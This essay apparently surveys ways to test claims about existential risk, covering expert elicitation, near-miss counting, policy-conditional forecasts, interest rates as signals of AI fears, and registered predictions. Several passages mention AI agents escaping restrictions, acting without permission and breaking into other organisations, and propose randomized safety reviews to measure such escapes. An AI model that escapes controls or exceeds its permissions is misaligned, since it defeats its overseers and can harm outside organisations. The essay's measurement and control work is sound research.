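The claim that control over dangerous technology has weakened since the 1950s is vaguer. A testable version is that, compared with 1955, more groups can build something that kills a million people, and outsiders detect and stop a smaller share of those who break the rules. Testing this would require data on the staff, money and time such work takes, and on how long outsiders take to discover a violation. Evidence that the number of capable groups stayed flat, or that outsiders caught violators sooner, would count against the claim. Governments and small groups need separate scores, because control over one can improve while control over the other gets worse.

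The claim about AI is that if the leading countries gain the power by 2030 to limit and to stop the training of the largest AI systems, AI will be less likely to kill everyone by 2046 than if they don't gain that power. Only one of these futures will happen, but the claim also predicts fewer dangerous systems and fewer escapes over that period, without an equal rise in secret military work or in the risk of war over enforcement. It would look wrong if the limits just moved development to other countries at the same pace. A disaster in 2060, after the limits had lapsed, would not refute the claim, but would make it much less reassuring.

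### How good the available methods are

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. It informally rates ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness to policymakers.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
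|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
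| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The doomsday argument is an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our position in the sequence of all humans. Bayesian networks are diagrams of linked events in which the chance of each event depends on the others, so unlike simple fault trees, they can represent several safeguards failing for the same reason. The best methods are hard to use, and 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion.

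A risk can remain very uncertain even when the method for calculating it is clear. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that experiments on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues want researchers to make more use of structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their answers. To measure a trend, the same experts would have to answer again years later. Researchers did this for sea-level rise, asking the same question two years apart and forbidding the experts to look up their first answers. A changed answer is hard to interpret, though, because the expert may have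 learned something or may have been guessing both times.

A panel surveyed again after five years could also be asked about supervolcanoes as a control, because the danger from them changes very little in that time. If the panel's estimates for supervolcanoes rose as much as its estimates for engineered pathogens, the panel had probably become more pessimistic in general.

In a reply to the review, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum agreed that past events can't supply these probabilities, and argued that researchers have to trade rigour against ease of use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought the field could easily do better on both. They seem right, because many of the claims they reviewed included neither written assumptions nor a range, and adding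 these takes almost no effort.

### Counting near misses and capable groups

Near misses are good evidence when we know how they relate to the disaster itself. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.004 probability of hitting the earth each year. A century of records would most likely contain no impacts, so counting only impacts would underestimate the danger. But an asteroid on a random path is about a hundred times as likely to pass within ten earth radii of the planet's centre as to strike it, if we ignore gravity. The same century should therefore contain about forty close passes, enough to estimate the impact rate to within roughly 16%.

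Nobody knows the equivalent ratio of false alarms to nuclear wars. There might be one war for every hundred false alarms or one for every ten thousand, and the ratio could change whenever engineers add a safeguard or leaders start to distrust one another.

Governments and companies also conceal incidents, so the number on record can rise because fewer are concealed, even if the danger has not grown. Suppose that 40 serious incidents happen in one decade and outsiders learn of 10 of them. In the next decade, 27 happen and outsiders learn of 20. The recorded total doubles, although the real total falls by about a third. This could easily happen with AI, since companies have only recently begun to disclose what their agents do without permission.

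Ecologists have a partial remedy, which they use to count animals that hide. If one team of investigators finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's incidents. It probably found about half of everything, so the true total is around 60. This assumes that the teams search independently and all incidents are equally easy to find. But dramatic incidents will turn up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

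Counting the people able to cause mass death would test the claim about control more directly, but it is hard to count people who have never tried. It may be easier to measure how hard the work is. Every few years, a laboratory could record how many people, months and dollars it takes to build a harmless virus of a fixed size from its genetic sequence. If those figures fell, more groups could do similar work with a dangerous virus. This test would not measure how many people want to do that, or whether vaccines and air filters had improved faster.

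The delay before outsiders discover a violation is another possible indicator. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke the treaty for about 14 years before the first senior defector described it, whereas scientists reported the banned CFC emissions after about six. Such cases don't show that detection is getting faster, because recent violations that outsiders already know about are bound to have short delays. A programme that began in 2020 and stays hidden for 14 years won't enter the data until 2034.

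### Forecasts and comparisons that depend on a policy

To test whether controlling AI development lowers risk, one could ask forecasters to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2046 if the United States and China sign a treaty that limits AI training, and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two estimates may not be the effect of the treaty, because whatever would persuade governments to sign may also be evidence of how dangerous AI is.

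Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and governments find out which before they decide.

| | If AI is dangerous | If AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a treaty | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 10% | 1% |

The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But a perfectly accurate forecaster who doesn't yet know which case is real would give a 4.1% chance of catastrophe if governments sign and 2.8% if they don't. Someone who took this difference to be the treaty's effect would conclude that signing makes catastrophe about one and a half times as likely.

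Forecasters could instead suppose that a coin toss decides whether the treaty takes effect. That would be the right question, but no government will decide a treaty this way, so nobody can score the answers. Smaller decisions can be randomized. A company or regulator could randomly choose half of a large set of AI experiments for an extra safety review, then compare how often agents broke their restrictions in each half. This would measure whether reviews prevent escapes, which is one step in the argument that control prevents extinction.

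Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters did much worse on events more than 12 months away, and that prediction market prices become biased when the outcome is distant. Like the 2022 tournament, the forecasting site Metaculus cannot pay out on its question about human extinction, so it asks people to answer in good faith. One proposal is to create a market for places in survival shelters, which people would value more as they became more worried. Another is to bet on smaller disasters that humanity would survive, such as a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon.

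Comparing restrained technologies with unrestrained ones has the same problem as the treaty forecasts, because people more readily restrain technologies that are worth little to them or easy to monitor, and those might have caused less harm anyway. No technology in either group has caused human extinction, so the comparison also needs a lesser outcome, such as accidents or the number of groups that acquire the technology. A fairer test would compare work that a rule interrupted with similar work that it did not cover. For example, the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, while similar studies outside the rule continued. Researchers could compare laboratory infections in the two groups before, during and after the pause. They would have to include laboratories abroad, in case the work moved there, and there might still be too few infections for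 a clear answer.

### What savers and investors believe

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so economists can use saving to measure fear without asking people about it. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) compared postwar private saving in the United States with two measures of the nuclear threat, the setting of the Doomsday Clock and the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater, and the effect was large and statistically significant. Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Many other things changed during those decades, and the Clock reflects the judgement of the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, not ordinary savers.

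Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided some of these problems by comparing individuals. In telephone surveys from April and October 1990, they found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. So at least some people seem to act on their fear of nuclear war.

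The same reasoning applies to interest rates, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If people expect AI to kill everyone, they will save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. But if they expect AI to make everyone rich, they also have less reason to save. A standard rule that economists trace to Frank Ramsey puts the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, at roughly

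r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how much people dislike consuming more in some years than in others. Chow and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.53 on average from data on many countries. At that value, real rates should rise by about one percentage point if investors came to expect either a 1% yearly chance of extinction or growth 1.9 percentage points faster. So we can't tell from a rise in rates alone which of the two investors expect.

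In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Markets could well be underestimating it, because a bet on extinction pays badly. An investor who borrows heavily before a catastrophe can enjoy the money for a few years, but one who correctly bets that bond prices will fall when everyone dies collects nothing.

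The Cuban missile crisis suggests that investors and leaders can disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico implied a very small chance of nuclear war, while Kennedy thought the chance might be as high as one in two.

The simple prediction is that yields on US government bonds rise when the release of a major AI model makes investors expect either faster growth or extinction. The newest test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), examined 30 major releases from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that yields fell instead. The fall averaged more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

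In the simplest model, a typical AI model release lowered the expected yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or else lowered expected consumption growth by about half as much. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money loses its value. But Andrews and Farboodi describe several other explanations for the fall in yields. AI might enrich people who save a lot, who would then buy more bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) further complicates the interpretation by finding that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

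Interest rates can also rise without any fear of extinction or hope of abundance. Maresca (2025) modelled an economy in which richer households will control more of the AI workforce when it arrives, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, that prospect alone raised rates substantially before the AI arrived. Ordinary policy also affects rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that one Federal Reserve governor blamed recent fiscal policy, including tariffs, for strong downward pressure on the economy's natural interest rate.

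Andrews and Farboodi describe a way to rule extinction out as the cause of some price changes. An asset that pays out only in 2046 is worth nothing to its owner if everyone is dead by then. If the chance of that rises from zero to 10%, every such asset should lose a tenth of its value, and the ratio between any two of their prices should stay the same. So if the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else. An unchanged ratio is much weaker evidence, because the prospect of unlimited abundance would also lower the prices without changing their ratio.

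Even in a perfect market, interest rates could reveal only what investors believe about extinction risk. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% would raise rates by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of inflation, taxes and central banks. Inflation-linked bonds have existed in most countries for only a few decades, so they can't provide a comparison with 1926.

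### Flint's test and the pauses of 2026

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint proposes a test of coordination that doesn't depend on forecasts of catastrophe. The test compares the speed at which a technology spreads with the speed that profit alone would set, given customers' demand and the supply of whatever the technology needs. If the two match, he infers that people are probably not coordinating. For example, if nuclear weapons had spread at the speed profit would set, humanity might have carefully chosen that speed as the wisest one, but it would be much more likely that nobody had chosen a speed at all.

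The strength of this inference depends on how often a coordinated world would choose the same speed. Suppose an uncoordinated world always moves at the profit-driven speed, and a coordinated one would choose it one time in ten. Observing that speed then favours lack of coordination by 10 to 1. Someone who thinks markets usually find about the right speed, as they seem to with umbrellas, might say one time in two, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1.

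Flint accepts that a gap between the two speeds wouldn't show that people were handling AI well, since careless regulation on top of careless development would also produce one. The profit-driven speed is also hard to calculate. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. If they are overbuilding, AI is advancing faster than profit justifies, and the extra speed could hide the effect of restraint.

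OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, though the first covered only part of its training. If spending on AI doubles every year, a 25-day delay across the whole industry would lower spending on any given date by about 5%. Only one company paused, so the real gap was probably smaller, and no forecast of a yearly doubling is accurate enough for researchers to detect it.

A closer comparison would use OpenAI's schedule from before the pauses. If its next models were ready on time, the pauses changed nothing in Flint's sense. If they were late while rivals kept to their schedules, there was a gap, but profit might still explain it, because a company whose agents break into other organisations can lose customers and face lawsuits. The pauses would be better evidence of coordination if rivals had also stopped and accepted losses that none of them would have accepted alone.

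### Predictions to register now

People on each side could publish probabilities for the following events before they know the results. Somebody who believes a claim should be fairly willing to make each prediction that tests it.

| Prediction | Deadline | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| An expert panel puts extinction risk at least ten times higher for 2026 than for 1926, but gives the same supervolcano risk for both years | End of 2028 | Fewer experts than expected believe that total risk has risen sharply |
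| In a new laboratory trial, novices with AI complete the steps for making a virus at least twice as often as novices without it | End of 2028 | AI is not yet making this skill much less scarce |
| The United States or Russia deploys more long-range nuclear warheads than New START allowed | End of 2028 | Restraint can outlast a treaty |
| AI experiments chosen by lot for extra review have at least a third fewer escapes than the rest | End of 2029 | This kind of control does little to prevent escapes |
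| The largest AI training run of 2029 uses at least half the computing power that analysts now predict from prices and demand alone | End of 2029 | Something other than profit slowed AI down, or demand collapsed |
| No government forces a company to stop a large AI training run for 90 days or more | End of 2029 | At least one government can control AI development when a company objects |

In the 2025 laboratory trial, the success rate without AI was 6.6%. A new trial would need around 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.
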